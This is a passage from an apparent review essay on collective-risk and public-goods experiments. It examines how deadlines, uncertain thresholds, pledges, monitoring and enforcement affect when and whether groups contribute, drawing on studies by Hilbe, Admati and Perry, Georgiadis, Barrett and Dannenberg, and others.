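An uncertain target did more damage. In one setting, groups succeeded 95 percent of the time when the target was known, 80 percent when it varied somewhat at random, and 50 percent when it varied more. When the target was uncertain, some players gave more than their fair share and others gave nothing. At high risk, average payments were still about half of the endowment, so the groups failed more often without giving less overall. This uncertainty is a problem for groups that start late, because a group that can raise at most 120 euros will fail if the target turns out to be 124.

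All of these simulations have a known last round, so they don't show how the same players would behave without a deadline.

### When early payers do better

The follow-up study by Hilbe and colleagues found that players' tendency to pay late depends on the risk. In their two-player, two-round game, nobody pays in either round if the risk is below 50 percent. At somewhat higher risks, most of the population pays in the first round. Players shift towards the second round only when the risk is high, and as it approaches certainty, second-round payments become twice as common as first-round ones.

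Early payers do well at intermediate risks because conditional cooperators reward them for starting. But two conditional cooperators who meet miss the target. At a 60 percent risk, this leaves each with 40 percent of their endowment on average, not much below the half they would have kept by succeeding. At a 95 percent risk, it leaves them with 5 percent. This is probably why conditional cooperators lose ground at high risk, and the reward for going first disappears with them. Two late fair-sharers who meet always reach the target and keep half their endowment at any risk.

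In the longer games, average payments in the last round came close to the maximum, but players still made some early payments however many rounds there were. The timing was between an even spread and pure waiting, but closer to waiting. Random copying errors may explain some of the early payments, since they keep producing players who pay early whether or not it benefits them.

Hilbe and colleagues compared their simulation with the high-risk groups of 2008. Payments rose over time in both, but the simulated players delayed considerably more than the real people did. Hilbe and colleagues suggest several reasons. The simulated players respond only to the total in the account, while people may also respond to what particular individuals did in the last round. People may also have felt that they ought to pay a fair amount each round. Finally, the participants in 2008 played only once, so they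 had no chance to learn that waiting was to their advantage. Hilbe and colleagues expect experienced players to delay more.

The late rise seen in 2008 did not appear in any of the later experiments in Barcelona, Brussels and Bonn, which makes the simulated delay look even less typical. A known deadline does not routinely make first-time players wait. The prediction about experienced players could still be right, but testing it requires people who play the game many times.

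### Worthwhile projects that nobody finishes

The idea that people who pay early are easy to exploit has an older source in economics. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) study two partners who take turns paying towards a project until it is complete. Neither partner can recover past payments or commit to future ones. Admati and Perry find that some projects remain unfinished even though they are worth more to the partners than they cost.

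Samejima (2020), in *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step*, sets out a simple version of the game, following work by Compte and Jehiel. Suppose a project costs 120 euros and is worth 60 to partner A and 80 to partner B. Neither would pay for it alone, but together they would gain 20. Each values a euro in the next period at 90 cents today, and there is no deadline.

B will finish the project once 80 euros or less remain to be paid, because finishing is worth 80 euros to B. This makes it dangerous for B to go first. If B opens with 50 euros, 70 remain, and A does best to pay nothing. B cannot recover the 50 euros and still gains by paying another 70 for a benefit of 80, so B ends up paying the whole 120 euros.

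B therefore waits for A to bring the remaining cost down to 80 euros. A pays 40 euros, and B pays the other 80 in the next period. A gains 14 euros, because a benefit of 60 in the next period is worth 54 today. B gains nothing. If B has the first turn, B passes, and the project takes one period longer than necessary.

If the project instead costs 136 euros, it is still worth doing, because the partners together value it at 140. A would have to pay 56 euros to bring the remaining cost down to 80, but the benefit is worth only 54 to A today, so A pays nothing and the project never starts. In general, if the lower valuation is V₁, the higher is V₂ and a euro next period is worth δ today, the partners never start a project whose cost lies between δV₁ + V₂ and V₁ + V₂. This range narrows as the partners become more patient.

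In Admati and Perry's original model, the partners pay in many small steps. Samejima reports that Compte and Jehiel traced these steps to the assumptions that large payments are disproportionately costly and that both partners value the project equally. Without these assumptions, the partners make at most two large payments, so the small steps are weaker support for Schelling's advice than they appear.

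Impatience stops the 136-euro project but not the collective-risk game, where players receive their remaining money at the end regardless of when they paid. In both games, players can't recover what they have paid, so those who pay early are open to further demands. Taking turns led to a related problem in Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations, where ten players who paid one after another did worse at high risk than players who all paid at once in each of ten rounds.

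Admati and Perry's partners wait even without a deadline. Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar (2022), in *Collaboration Between and Within Groups*, likewise find groups that do nothing or advance too gradually in a model without a deadline, and *Noncooperative Dynamic Contribution to a Public Project* finds that groups without a binding agreement abandon large worthwhile projects and take too long over the others. The motive for waiting therefore exists without a deadline. A known deadline adds a date until which waiting is safe, but it is hard to attribute any more of the delay to it.

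Admati and Perry also propose a remedy, the subscription game, in which partners promise amounts and pay only if the promises cover the full cost. The outcome is then efficient. Promising protects B from paying more than 80 euros in total. After paying 50 euros, B would still pay up to 80 more, but after promising 50, B would promise at most another 30, because B will have to pay the 50 as well.

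Samejima shows that a player can gain by making a limited promise. If only B can promise in advance to pay the last 60 euros of the 120-euro project, A pays the first 60 at once and B gains 20 euros instead of nothing. A player who pays their fair share late in the collective-risk game gets a similar advantage without making a promise, because the limit on each payment prevents them from paying more than 20 euros after round five.

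### Greed, fear or caution

Late payment can look like free-riding, since a player who pays nothing for five rounds may be hoping that the others will reach the target without them. Hilbe and colleagues cite a political example from Drazen and Grilli, who argue that governments put off necessary economic reforms when one party is trying to shift the cost onto the other party's supporters.

A player who fears that the group will fail also pays nothing for five rounds, but does so to avoid wasting money and may be willing to pay a fair share once success looks likely. The late fair-sharers in the simulations fit neither description. They pay their full share, and waiting prevents others from leaving them to pay more. A low balance at halfway is therefore very weak evidence of how selfish the players are.

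The first two motives do lead to different behaviour when the rules or the other players change.

| Change | Player who hopes that others will pay | Player who fears that the group will fail |
|---|---|---|
| The others start paying more | Pays less | Pays more |
| Failed groups get their contributions back | Still waits | Pays earlier |
| No player may pay more than 20 euros in total | Stops waiting for others to cover | Still waits for signs of trust |

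The refund would have to come before the draw that decides whether players lose their money. Otherwise, players would pay into the common account just to keep their money safe. The 20-euro limit, by contrast, makes every player's contribution necessary to reach the target from the first round. It would also remove the late fair-sharer's reason for waiting, so an experimenter would need to look at total contributions to tell that player from a free-rider. A free-rider tries to contribute less than 20 euros in total, while a late fair-sharer contributes the full amount.

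Asking players what they expect would also help. Someone who predicts that the group will succeed but contributes nothing is probably free-riding, while someone who predicts failure may be afraid. Experimenters would have to ask before each round, because players who have just seen their group fail may wrongly remember expecting failure.

A payment of 20 euros to a group that fails costs the player only 2 euros on average at a 90 percent risk, but 10 at a 50 percent risk, because the player might have lost the money anyway. Players who delay for fear of waste should therefore delay less as the risk rises, if they think in terms of average earnings. Free-riders have more reason to delay at high risk, because the others are then willing to pay more to save the group. The clear delay among the 90 percent groups of 2008 is some evidence of free-riding or caution. It isn't strong evidence, since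 people can resent paying while others keep their money, even when it costs them little on average.

An experiment on collective risk provides direct evidence that groups contain both kinds of player. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that letting players communicate their feelings and expectations had no effect on genuine free-riders, but it made players who were inclined to cooperate better at persisting when the group had fallen behind. Such messages should have made little difference to anyone if greed were the only cause of inaction, so some of the cooperative players' inaction came from losing confidence.

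### Why early payments can matter and still be rare

Hilbe and colleagues describe early payments as a catalyst, which also explains why these payments later decline. Once paying has spread, players can rely on one another and no longer need early payments as a signal.

On this account, players in an experienced population pay late because they trust one another. Thirty payments in a row have to arrive without a single failure, and players who doubted one another would not stake their money on that. Strangers facing the task for the first time lack this trust. If they copy an experienced group's timing, they take on the same risk of narrowly missing the target and give up the early payments from which they might have learned whether to trust one another.

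A long series of games with the same pool of people would test this. If Hilbe and colleagues are right, payments should start early and gradually come later over successive games, without a fall in the success rate. If greed causes the delay, more groups should miss the target as payments get later, and some players should finish well below 20 euros while others finish well above.

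## The case that a firm deadline makes groups finish

The partners in Admati and Perry's model delay even without a deadline, and several economists see a deadline as the solution. In these economists' models, partners put off work because they can always do it later and somebody else may do it first. A deadline takes away the option of doing it later.

These models describe teams that want to achieve something, while players in a collective-risk dilemma want to avoid a loss. A collective-risk dilemma always needs a last round. Without one, the 2008 groups could never have missed the target, and nobody would have lost any money. The date of the last round and the players' belief in it can vary.

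### Why partners put work off

In *Collaborating*, Bonatti and Hörner (2011) study a team whose members cannot see how hard the others work. The project may be impossible, and even if it is possible, nobody knows how long it will take. One success by any member completes it for everybody. Külpmann (2025) explains in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* that the cost of work in this model rises in proportion to the amount done, and that members lose confidence in the project as they work without success.

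Suppose success is worth 1,000 euros to each of two partners, who both think there is a 50 percent chance that the project is possible. A full week's work costs a partner 10 euros and, if the project is possible, has a 5 percent chance of success. The week's work is then worth 25 euros on average to the partner who does it, a net gain of 15 euros.

That partner may still prefer to do it next week. If money loses 1 percent of its value for each week's wait, postponing the work costs 1 percent of 15 euros, or 15 cents. But the other partner may succeed in the meantime, which would save the first partner the 10 euros that the work costs. The chance of this is 2.5 percent if the other partner works full time, so waiting saves 25 cents on average. Waiting is therefore better than working if the other partner works full time, but not if the other does nothing. The cost of waiting equals the average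 saving when each partner works 60 percent of the week, even though a full week's work is worth 50 euros to the pair and costs only 10.

The partners slow down further as failures make them doubt the project. Once they think it is only 25 percent likely to be possible, each works 20 percent of the week, by the same calculation. They would stop altogether if that likelihood fell to 20 percent, but they lose confidence more and more slowly as they work less, so they never reach that point. Bonatti and Hörner find that, in general, collaboration dwindles but does not cease while the project remains unfinished.

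Bonatti and Hörner find that adding partners makes the delay worse, so larger teams take longer to succeed. With three partners, the combined work of the other two makes waiting attractive to each. At a 50 percent chance that the project is possible, each therefore works 30 percent of the week, and the team does less in total than two partners would. Eleven partners each work 6 percent of the week, which adds up to about two-thirds of one person's full-time work.

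### What an end date changes

Now suppose the two partners must stop after twelve weeks. If both plan to work full time until then, neither can make up a skipped week later. Even the first week's work is worth slightly more than the 10 euros it costs, after allowing for the chance that later work would have succeeded anyway. Both partners therefore work full time.

Together they put in up to 24 weeks of work, compared with about 12 over the same period without a deadline. Bonatti and Hörner find that deadlines help reduce free-riding in teams like this one, but the benefit here is small. Each partner can expect only slightly more than the 240 euros or so they would get on average without a deadline, because they do more work early but lose any chance to succeed later. They could each expect about 275 euros if they worked full time until the project was only 10 percent likely to be possible,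 but a deadline late enough to allow this would also give them time to slacken at the start.

Another option is to let partners see one another's work, but Bonatti and Hörner find that better monitoring does not necessarily help. Suppose partner A does nothing for a week. If B cannot see this, B takes the lack of success as a bad sign and loses some confidence in the project. If B can see it, B knows that the project has been tested less and stays more hopeful, so A's idleness leads B to work harder later. The effect of monitoring depends on the kind of news the partners are waiting for. Georgiadis (2017) reports in *Deadlines and infrequent monitoring in the dynamic provision of public goods* that Bonatti and Hörner later found that monitoring strengthens incentives in a version where the partners are waiting for bad news.

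Unlike in this model, players in the collective-risk game know the target is within reach, see every payment, and cannot complete the task in round two through a single lucky success. They also gain nothing by finishing early, so they have no reason to weigh impatience against the hope that others will do the work.

The effect of having no time to spare carries over to the game. Players who have paid nothing for five rounds under the 2008 rules are in the same position as the partners with twelve weeks, because anyone who skips a payment can't make it up. This suggests that a five-round game with the same 4-euro limit should work at least as well as a ten-round game. Hilbe and colleagues' simulations suggest the opposite, because extra rounds let conditional cooperators respond to an early payment. Which length works better depends on whether the players already trust one another. A shorter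 game removes the temptation to wait, but it also removes the chance for players without that trust to find out whether they should cooperate.

### When partners can hide their progress

In *Delay and Deadlines*, Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014) study how long a deadline should be when partners can hide both their effort and their successes. In their model, two partners work on a joint project. Each success adds value to the project, and the first adds the most. Either partner can end the project and collect its value for both, and delay lowers their payoffs.

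Suppose one week remains before the deadline. The first success is worth 100 euros to each partner, and the second is worth another 40. A week's work costs 15 euros and has a 30 percent chance of success. A partner who believes nobody has succeeded will work, because the expected gain is 30 euros. If that partner learns of a success, the expected gain falls to 12 euros, so they stop. A successful partner therefore has a reason to keep quiet, because the other's continued work also brings them 12 euros on average, minus the cost of a week's delay.

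Campbell and colleagues find that with a short deadline, unsuccessful partners work as hard as they can, while successful ones stop working and don't reveal their success. With a long deadline, partners work little at first and end the project once one succeeds. If nobody has succeeded by the time the deadline draws close, they behave as they would with a short one. Finished work then sits unused until the deadline. Campbell and colleagues connect this with Parkinson's Law, the saying that work fills the time available.

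The best deadline for the partners is long enough for productive work but short enough to avoid needless waiting. With that deadline, they do better when successes are private, because the chance to profit from a hidden success encourages them to work. If the deadline is too short, they may do better when successes are public.

This argument applies only to shared tasks where the parties can hide what they have done, so it doesn't apply to the 2008 game, where nobody can hide a payment. It still counts against the view that tighter deadlines are always better.

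### A known target with visible progress

The model in Georgiadis is closer to the collective-risk game. Partners work towards a known total, and each receives a reward when they reach it, if they do so by the deadline. They can see the total so far but not each other's effort. The more a partner does in one week, the harder each extra bit of work becomes, so doing too much at once is wasteful.

For example, suppose two partners must do 447 units of work between them. Doing *a* units in a week costs a partner *a*²/2 euros. Completion is worth 1,000 euros to each, and money again loses about 1 percent of its value per week. Georgiadis's formulas give these results.

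| Deadline | When the partners finish | Value of the project to each at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | Week 129 | 179 euros |
| Week 69 | Week 69 | 249 euros |
| Week 40 | Week 40 | 161 euros |
| Week 28 | They abandon it | 0 euros |

The best possible plan also finishes in week 69 and is worth 250 euros to each partner, so a deadline in that week removes almost all the loss from free-riding. In Georgiadis's own calculations, the best deadline is close to the ideal completion date for a wide range of projects. But in this example, a week 40 deadline is worse than no deadline, and a week 28 deadline prevents the partners from completing a worthwhile project.

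In Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations, successful players waited until the second half. Effort rises towards the end here too, but the partners do more at the start than the ideal plan requires. Since they work harder when completion is near, each has a reason to work early, bringing completion closer and encouraging the other. They also receive their reward as soon as they finish.

If the two partners finish on the final date and check the total only once before it, each has the opposite incentive, to hold back before the check. A partner who leaves two hours of work undone before then has to do only one of those hours afterwards, because the other partner makes up half the shortfall. Each partner therefore doubles their effort immediately after the check. With six partners, effort would rise sixfold. Early payers in the collective-risk game are easy to exploit for the same reason.

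Georgiadis finds that the partners follow the ideal plan if they agree on the right deadline and don't look at the total until then, because neither can pass unfinished work to the other before the deadline. But if the project wouldn't be worth the effort for one partner to complete alone, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody works. Partners who cannot see progress would have to trust one another from the start, which many groups of strangers don't.

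A group's effort can surge just before a deadline even when the group follows the plan that is best for everyone. Külpmann finds this pattern in a team that does not know how much work it needs to do. As the remaining time shrinks, the team has to fit the work still worth doing into fewer days.

### Agreements at the last minute

In bargaining experiments, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found in 1988 that agreements cluster near the deadline. This clustering appears to depend much less on the details of the bargaining than other features of the outcome do. Legal disputes showed a similar pattern in a sample of cases that Williams studied in 1983, where 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial.

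These figures show when people agree, but they are weak evidence of how many would have agreed with a different deadline. They therefore don't prove that deadlines produce agreements. If bargainers wait for the last minute whatever the date, an earlier deadline will bring agreements forward without increasing their number. A count of agreements also leaves out those who waited too long and got nothing.

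*Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* is a better test because it compares different amounts of time pressure and includes negotiations that failed. It reports more disagreements under greater pressure, especially when the two sides' first proposals were very different in spirit. Last-minute agreements made up a larger share of all agreements under pressure, but this effect disappeared when disagreements were counted too. People made similar first proposals and concessions however much time they had.

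Pressure also made bargainers less likely to settle on an equal split. That is a concern for collective-risk groups, where an equal split is the obvious solution. But two people dividing a sum have opposed interests over every euro, while players who are 4 euros short of the target all want somebody to pay. The experiment is therefore better evidence about disputes over who pays than about willingness to pay at all.

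### Campaigns that have to start early

All-or-nothing crowdfunding looks more like a collective-risk dilemma. People pledge money towards a project, everyone can see the total, and organisers collect the pledges only if the total reaches a target by a fixed date. But failed projects typically fall far short of their target, unlike the near misses in the collective-risk experiments. Kickstarter, a large crowdfunding platform, reported in October 2018 that about 36 percent of its projects had succeeded. Of those that failed, 84 percent had raised no more than a fifth of their target.

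Some of these projects may have been unattractive, so *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested the process in a laboratory where every project was worth funding. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for each project, which was worth an average of 600 to the group. Each person privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 dollars, and could pledge as often as they liked.

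Despite the deadline, campaigns that started slowly and had no added incentive failed, usually by a wide margin. People did not make up for a weak first half with a late burst of pledges. The median participant pledged twice in successful campaigns and once in unsuccessful ones. Cason and colleagues interpret this as conditional cooperation, because failed campaigns refund every pledge, so pledging early should make no difference financially.

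They then offered a 20 percent bonus on pledges made in the first half, payable only if the campaign failed. Somebody who pledged 50 dollars early would get 60 back after a failure. This gives even a pessimist a reason to pledge, and if enough of them do, the campaign succeeds and nobody pays the bonus.

When only pledges made in the first half of a campaign earned bonuses, the success rate rose by more than 50 percent relative to campaigns without bonuses, and people kept pledging in the second half. When Cason and colleagues offered bonuses on all pledges until the end, success rates rose too, but participants rushed to pledge in the last moments and sometimes failed to coordinate. Limiting bonuses to early pledges worked as well and cost less.

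Every campaign had a final deadline, so these results support an early date with money attached more than they support the final deadline itself. The effect could be weaker in a collective-risk dilemma, because early contributors to a failed group get nothing back, while backers of a failed crowdfunding campaign get a refund.

### Whether the group will keep to its own date

The example so far assumes that the two partners cannot move the twelve-week deadline. When they run out of time, they still think there is about a 23 percent chance that the project is possible. Another week's work costs 10 euros and is worth about 23 euros to the pair, so they would like to continue. If they foresee this at the start, they have no reason to treat week twelve as the end. Georgiadis notes the same problem in his own model, where partners who miss a deadline will want to postpone it, which undermines its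 purpose.

In a two-period version of the collective-risk game, two players hold 40 euros each and must together pay 40 by the end of the first period, or each faces a 90 percent risk of losing everything. Each can pay 20 euros or wait. If they miss the target and extend the deadline by one period, the delay costs each of them 2 euros, and they split the remaining payment equally.

| Choices in the first period | Average earnings if the deadline is firm | Earnings if they will extend it |
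|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 20 euros each | 20 euros each |
| One pays and one waits | Payer 2 euros, other player 4 euros | Payer 8 euros, other player 28 euros |
| Both wait | 4 euros each | 18 euros each |

With a firm deadline, a player who expects the other to pay does better by paying too. If the players expect an extension, each does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and end up with 18 euros instead of 20. They can't credibly threaten to refuse the extension, since after missing the target both would be worse off without it. The loss stays at 2 euros only because the second deadline is firm. If the players can extend that one too, they have the same reason to wait again, and each delay costs them another 2 euros.

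A deadline that can be extended can still work if delay is expensive enough. If delay costs each player 12 euros, a player who waits while the other pays keeps at most 18 euros, less than the 20 from paying on time. Both players paying on time is then an equilibrium again, even though they would still extend the deadline if neither had paid.

Georgiadis proposes a way to discourage delay without a fine. The partners agree to check on the ideal date whether the project is finished, and then not to check again for a long time. They can collect their reward only after a check, so if they haven't finished by the first one, they face a long wait. In the 447-unit example, finishing by week 69 is worthwhile only if the second check comes in about week 125 or later. If it came in week 89, a partner could do just over a third of their share before week 69 and split the rest with the other partner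 afterwards, which would raise the project's value to the partner who delayed from 250 to about 319 euros.

This replaces one promise with another, because partners who narrowly miss week 69 would want to check again the following week. The arrangement works only if somebody else controls the checks or some practical obstacle makes them hard to repeat. Giving control to a manager doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang find in *Project design with limited commitment and teams* (2014) that a manager who cannot commit to a project's goals in advance is tempted to extend the project as it progresses.

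In the ten-round experiments, the researchers set the last round and the players could not move it. The success rates therefore apply to groups facing a deadline they cannot control, such as a flood that will arrive whether or not the defences are ready. A group that sets its own deadline also has to convince its members that they will lose something if they are late.

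## The case that timing matters less than a clear threshold and enforcement

A deadline gives players a reason to pay only if missing the target costs them something. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg study groups that know roughly how much they could lose but may not know the threshold, the total they must pay to avoid the loss. Their results suggest that knowing the threshold matters far more than the timetable. Groups that knew it usually reached it in a single round of contributions, while groups that knew it only as a wide range never avoided the loss.

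### How an uncertain threshold brings back free-riding

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing 1 euro each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost 15 euros. Players first made a nonbinding proposal for the group total and a nonbinding pledge of their own contribution, and then they all contributed at once.

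If the other nine players each give their fair share of 15 chips, a player who gives nothing saves 6 euros but loses 15.75 euros. So, as in the 2008 game at a 90 percent risk, the players mainly need to trust one another to contribute.

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, the group does best to contribute all 200, because each expensive chip costs 1 euro and is worth 2 euros to the ten players together. But each chip above 100 lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who gives it, on top of the 5-cent return. If everyone else gives 20 chips, a player who gives only the ten cheap ones saves 10 euros and loses 2 euros on average. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best to hold back, although all would be better off if nobody did.

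Uncertainty about the size of the loss should not have this effect. If the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros, with an average of 15, a player who can bring the group to a known threshold has as much reason to do so as if the loss were exactly 15.

| What the players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of 15 euros | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
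| Threshold of 150, loss between 10 and 20 euros | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of 15 euros | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between 10 and 20 euros | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Sixteen of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four still faced at least an 80 percent risk of the loss, and all four suffered it. The two groups that missed a known threshold each failed because one player gave far less than they had pledged.

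Players also kept their pledges less often when the threshold was uncertain. With a known threshold, 98 percent of players gave at least what they had pledged, compared with 18 percent when only the threshold was uncertain. Average pledges were slightly higher in the uncertain-threshold groups, at 15.8 chips compared with 14.7, but average contributions were about half as large.

The groups with a known threshold did much better than the high-risk groups of 2008, half of which failed. But they had an easier task, because 6 euros is little to pay to avoid losing 15, and they could announce their intentions beforehand. Barrett and Dannenberg say that success depends on low costs and communication as well as a known threshold. Their experiment varied only what players knew about the threshold and the loss, so it cannot show how well a clear threshold would work without low costs and communication.

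### How much uncertainty is too much

In a second experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how wide the range of possible thresholds can be before cooperation breaks down. Call the loss X, the price of an expensive chip c and the return on it b. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip reduces a player's average loss by X/R. A player who expects the others to contribute enough to remove the risk should do the same so long as

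X/R + b ≥ c, which simplifies to R ≤ X/(c − b).

Barrett and Dannenberg compared five versions of the game, each with an average threshold of 150 chips. With a loss of 15 euros, a price of 1 euro and a return of 5 cents, the dividing line is a threshold range of 15.8 chips. Two versions were on one side of that line and three were on the other.

| Possible thresholds | Value of one more expensive chip to its giver | Result in ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
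|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 15.05 euros if it decides the outcome | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 1.55 euros | 4 removed the risk, 6 had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0.80 euros | None avoided the loss | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0.55 euros | None avoided the loss | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0.20 euros | None avoided the loss | 18% |

Widening the range by only 5 chips at each end, from 145–155 to 140–160, turned partial success into complete failure. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match the 2012 results exactly, so they appear to come from the same groups. The new evidence comes from the three ranges in between, which are also the ones that test where success gives way to failure.

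The larger the loss, the wider the range of possible thresholds at which cooperation can last. With a loss of 95 euros or more, it could last even with a range of 100 chips. By the same reasoning, in a one-round version of the 2008 game at a 90 percent risk, sharing the cost equally remains an equilibrium if the threshold may lie anywhere from 112 to 128 euros, but not if the range is wider than about 17 euros.

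Barrett and Dannenberg argue that when the range is too wide, fear of the loss no longer deters free-riders, so players need to create a penalty themselves. In the 100–200 game, for example, a fine of 80 cents for each chip short of 20 would make it worthwhile to give all 20. Their real-world example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that don't take part. Neither experiment included such a penalty, so evidence that enforcement works has to come from elsewhere.

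### Pledges without penalties

The ten-round game can test what promises add when players know the threshold. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) used the 2008 rules with a 50 percent risk of loss, except that a computer made the payments in the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it took 2 euros per round from every player. In the rest, it took 4 euros per round from three players and nothing from the other three, who were left richer. In all groups, the account held 36 euros when players began to choose for themselves.

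Some groups could also make non-binding pledges. After round three, each player in these groups announced how much they intended to pay over the remaining seven rounds, and after round seven they could revise this for the last three. Among groups with equal wealth, five of ten succeeded without pledges and seven of ten with them. Among unequal groups, two of ten succeeded without pledges and six of ten with them. Ten groups per condition are too few to settle either comparison, but overall, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and seven of 20 without. If pledges had no effect, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time.

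Players mostly kept their pledges. For the last three rounds, equal groups pledged an average of 29.60 euros and paid 30. They also made 71 percent more payments of 4 euros in those rounds than in the three before, so pledges seem to have helped them organise a late catch-up. That makes late payment less dangerous than in a game where players can't communicate.

Members of successful groups had also paid more early on, averaging 1.92 euros each in round four, compared with 1.25 in groups that failed. The difference was only about 4 euros per group, which a single large payment could make up later, so it probably mattered as a signal. It may also just reflect who was in each group, since generous players are likely to pay more in every round.

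*An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) then tested promises where the incentives are much worse. In pledge and review, which is central to the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, parties announce their own contributions and others later assess them, without enforcement. Players in groups of five had 20 chips each, 15 of them expensive. They stood to lose 20 euros, and the threshold lay between 50 and 100 chips. This range is more than twice as wide as the formula allows, so giving an expensive chip again cost 1 euro and returned an average of only 45 cents to the giver.

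Each group chose a target, its members made pledges, and they contributed in two stages. In three versions of the game, players also graded one another on the scale used in German schools, either before contributing, between the two stages, or after both. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Without a review, players proposed group targets of about 79 chips. Their proposals were about 13 chips higher with a review before or after the contributions, and about 6 chips higher with a review between the stages, though the latter difference is not statistically significant. Players who faced a higher target raised their pledges almost in proportion. But each extra chip pledged went with only about a third of a chip more in contributions, holding constant what the player expected the others to give.

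Contributions rose most with the review at the end, to 19 percent above their level without a review, and the average risk of loss fell from 84 to 62 percent. With about ten groups in each version, this result is on the edge of statistical significance (P = 0.112), and the other two reviews had no significant effect on contributions. A fall of 22 percentage points in the risk of loss would be worth 4.40 euros to each player, so reviews could still be useful, but the experiment shows that higher targets and pledges are poor evidence of higher contributions.

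First-stage contributions were more informative. In groups that gave at least 75 chips, members contributed an average of 12.6 chips each in that stage, and only one of the 11 groups contained anyone who gave five or fewer. The six groups that gave no more than 50 chips averaged 1.66 such players, and the other members of those groups responded by cutting their own contributions in the second stage. A second stage lets players reward cooperation, but one or two free-riders can also lead the rest to contribute less.

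### When players can reject one another's pledges

Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, found a clearer benefit from a procedure with a similar name. They gave two players 12 units of money each. Every unit contributed gave each player three-quarters of a unit, so a player always earned more by keeping it. In one version, the players simply contributed. In another, they made pledges and then voted on them. If both approved, the pledges took effect automatically, and if either objected, both kept their 12 units.

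Without a vote, a player who offers 12 units when the other offers nothing ends up with 9, while the other ends up with 21. Voting lets the generous player object and keep 12. If both offer 12, they approve the deal and end up with 18 each. With voting, a player can therefore make a generous offer without risking ending up below 12.

The vote also makes low offers risky. If one player offers 12 units and the other 6, they would earn 13.50 and 19.50. By objecting, the first player lowers their own earnings by 1.50 and the other's by 7.50. Players used only about 6 percent of votes to punish a partner at their own expense, but the possibility may have discouraged low offers.

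Players met a new partner in each of 20 rounds. Average contributions were 5.5 units with the vote and 2.6 without it, and earnings were about 10 percent higher with the vote. Contributions fell over time without the vote but not with it. In two further versions, players received either 6 or 18 units if a deal failed, depending on a random draw. The vote still raised earnings by about 10 percent, although contributions were lower than in the version where both players kept 12.

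In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, by contrast, a bad grade did not cancel anything, and a player who had promised 20 chips could still give none. This is the most likely reason for the different results, but comparing the experiments cannot prove it because they also differed in group size, number of repetitions and whether there was a threshold.

Lippert and Tremewan conclude that the vote helps conditional cooperators test their partners "risk free". Schelling's small instalments also let players test their partners, but at a small cost, whereas binding approval lets them learn how others will respond before they pay anything. Dividing a task into stages may therefore be most useful to groups that cannot make binding agreements.

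### One commitment for everyone

A third experiment helps separate the effect of enforcement from that of the agreement's form. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) had four players negotiate how much to invest in a shared project. The project had no threshold, and the players differed in wealth and in how much they gained from it.

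Some groups negotiated a single minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all who had joined the negotiation. In other groups, each player set only their own commitment. In the rest, players had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each member. The experiment tested each procedure both with binding commitments and with commitments that players could ignore.

| What the players negotiated | Investment if commitments were binding | Investment if they were not |
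|---|---|---|
| One minimum for everyone | 83% of the best possible amount | 52% |
| Each player's own commitment | 45% | 34% |
| A separate amount for each player | 48% | 34% |

Enforcement helped in every case, but it added 31 percentage points with a single common minimum and only 11 with individual commitments. A player who raises their own commitment has to invest more and gets nothing from the others in return, whereas a player who proposed the lowest common minimum can raise everyone's investment by raising that proposal, and never has to invest more than they proposed.

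Players who set their own commitments also promised less when the promises were binding (40 percent of the best possible amount) than when they could ignore them (65 percent). But they invested more when the promises were binding, so judging an agreement by the size of its promises would have favoured the non-binding version, which achieved less.

Groups that negotiated separate amounts reached agreement only 43 percent of the time. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made the players identical, negotiating separate amounts did as well as setting a single minimum, with investments of 58 and 57 percent. A uniform commitment therefore seems to help by settling how much each player contributes. In a collective-risk game with equal players, equal shares of the threshold are already an obvious choice, so a uniform commitment would probably help more in groups with rich and poor members.

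This also clarifies Lippert and Tremewan's result. In their procedure, pledges became binding only if both players accepted the pair. A pledge that binds a player whatever the others do gives a conditional cooperator much less protection.

### Penalties that players can avoid

Enforcement can fail even when players pay every penalty they owe. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) put 371 participants in groups of three and had each choose how much to produce. Producing more earned a player more money but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out their earnings for the round. The risk rose smoothly, without a threshold. The group would do best if each player produced 19.2 units, but the equilibrium was 25.8.

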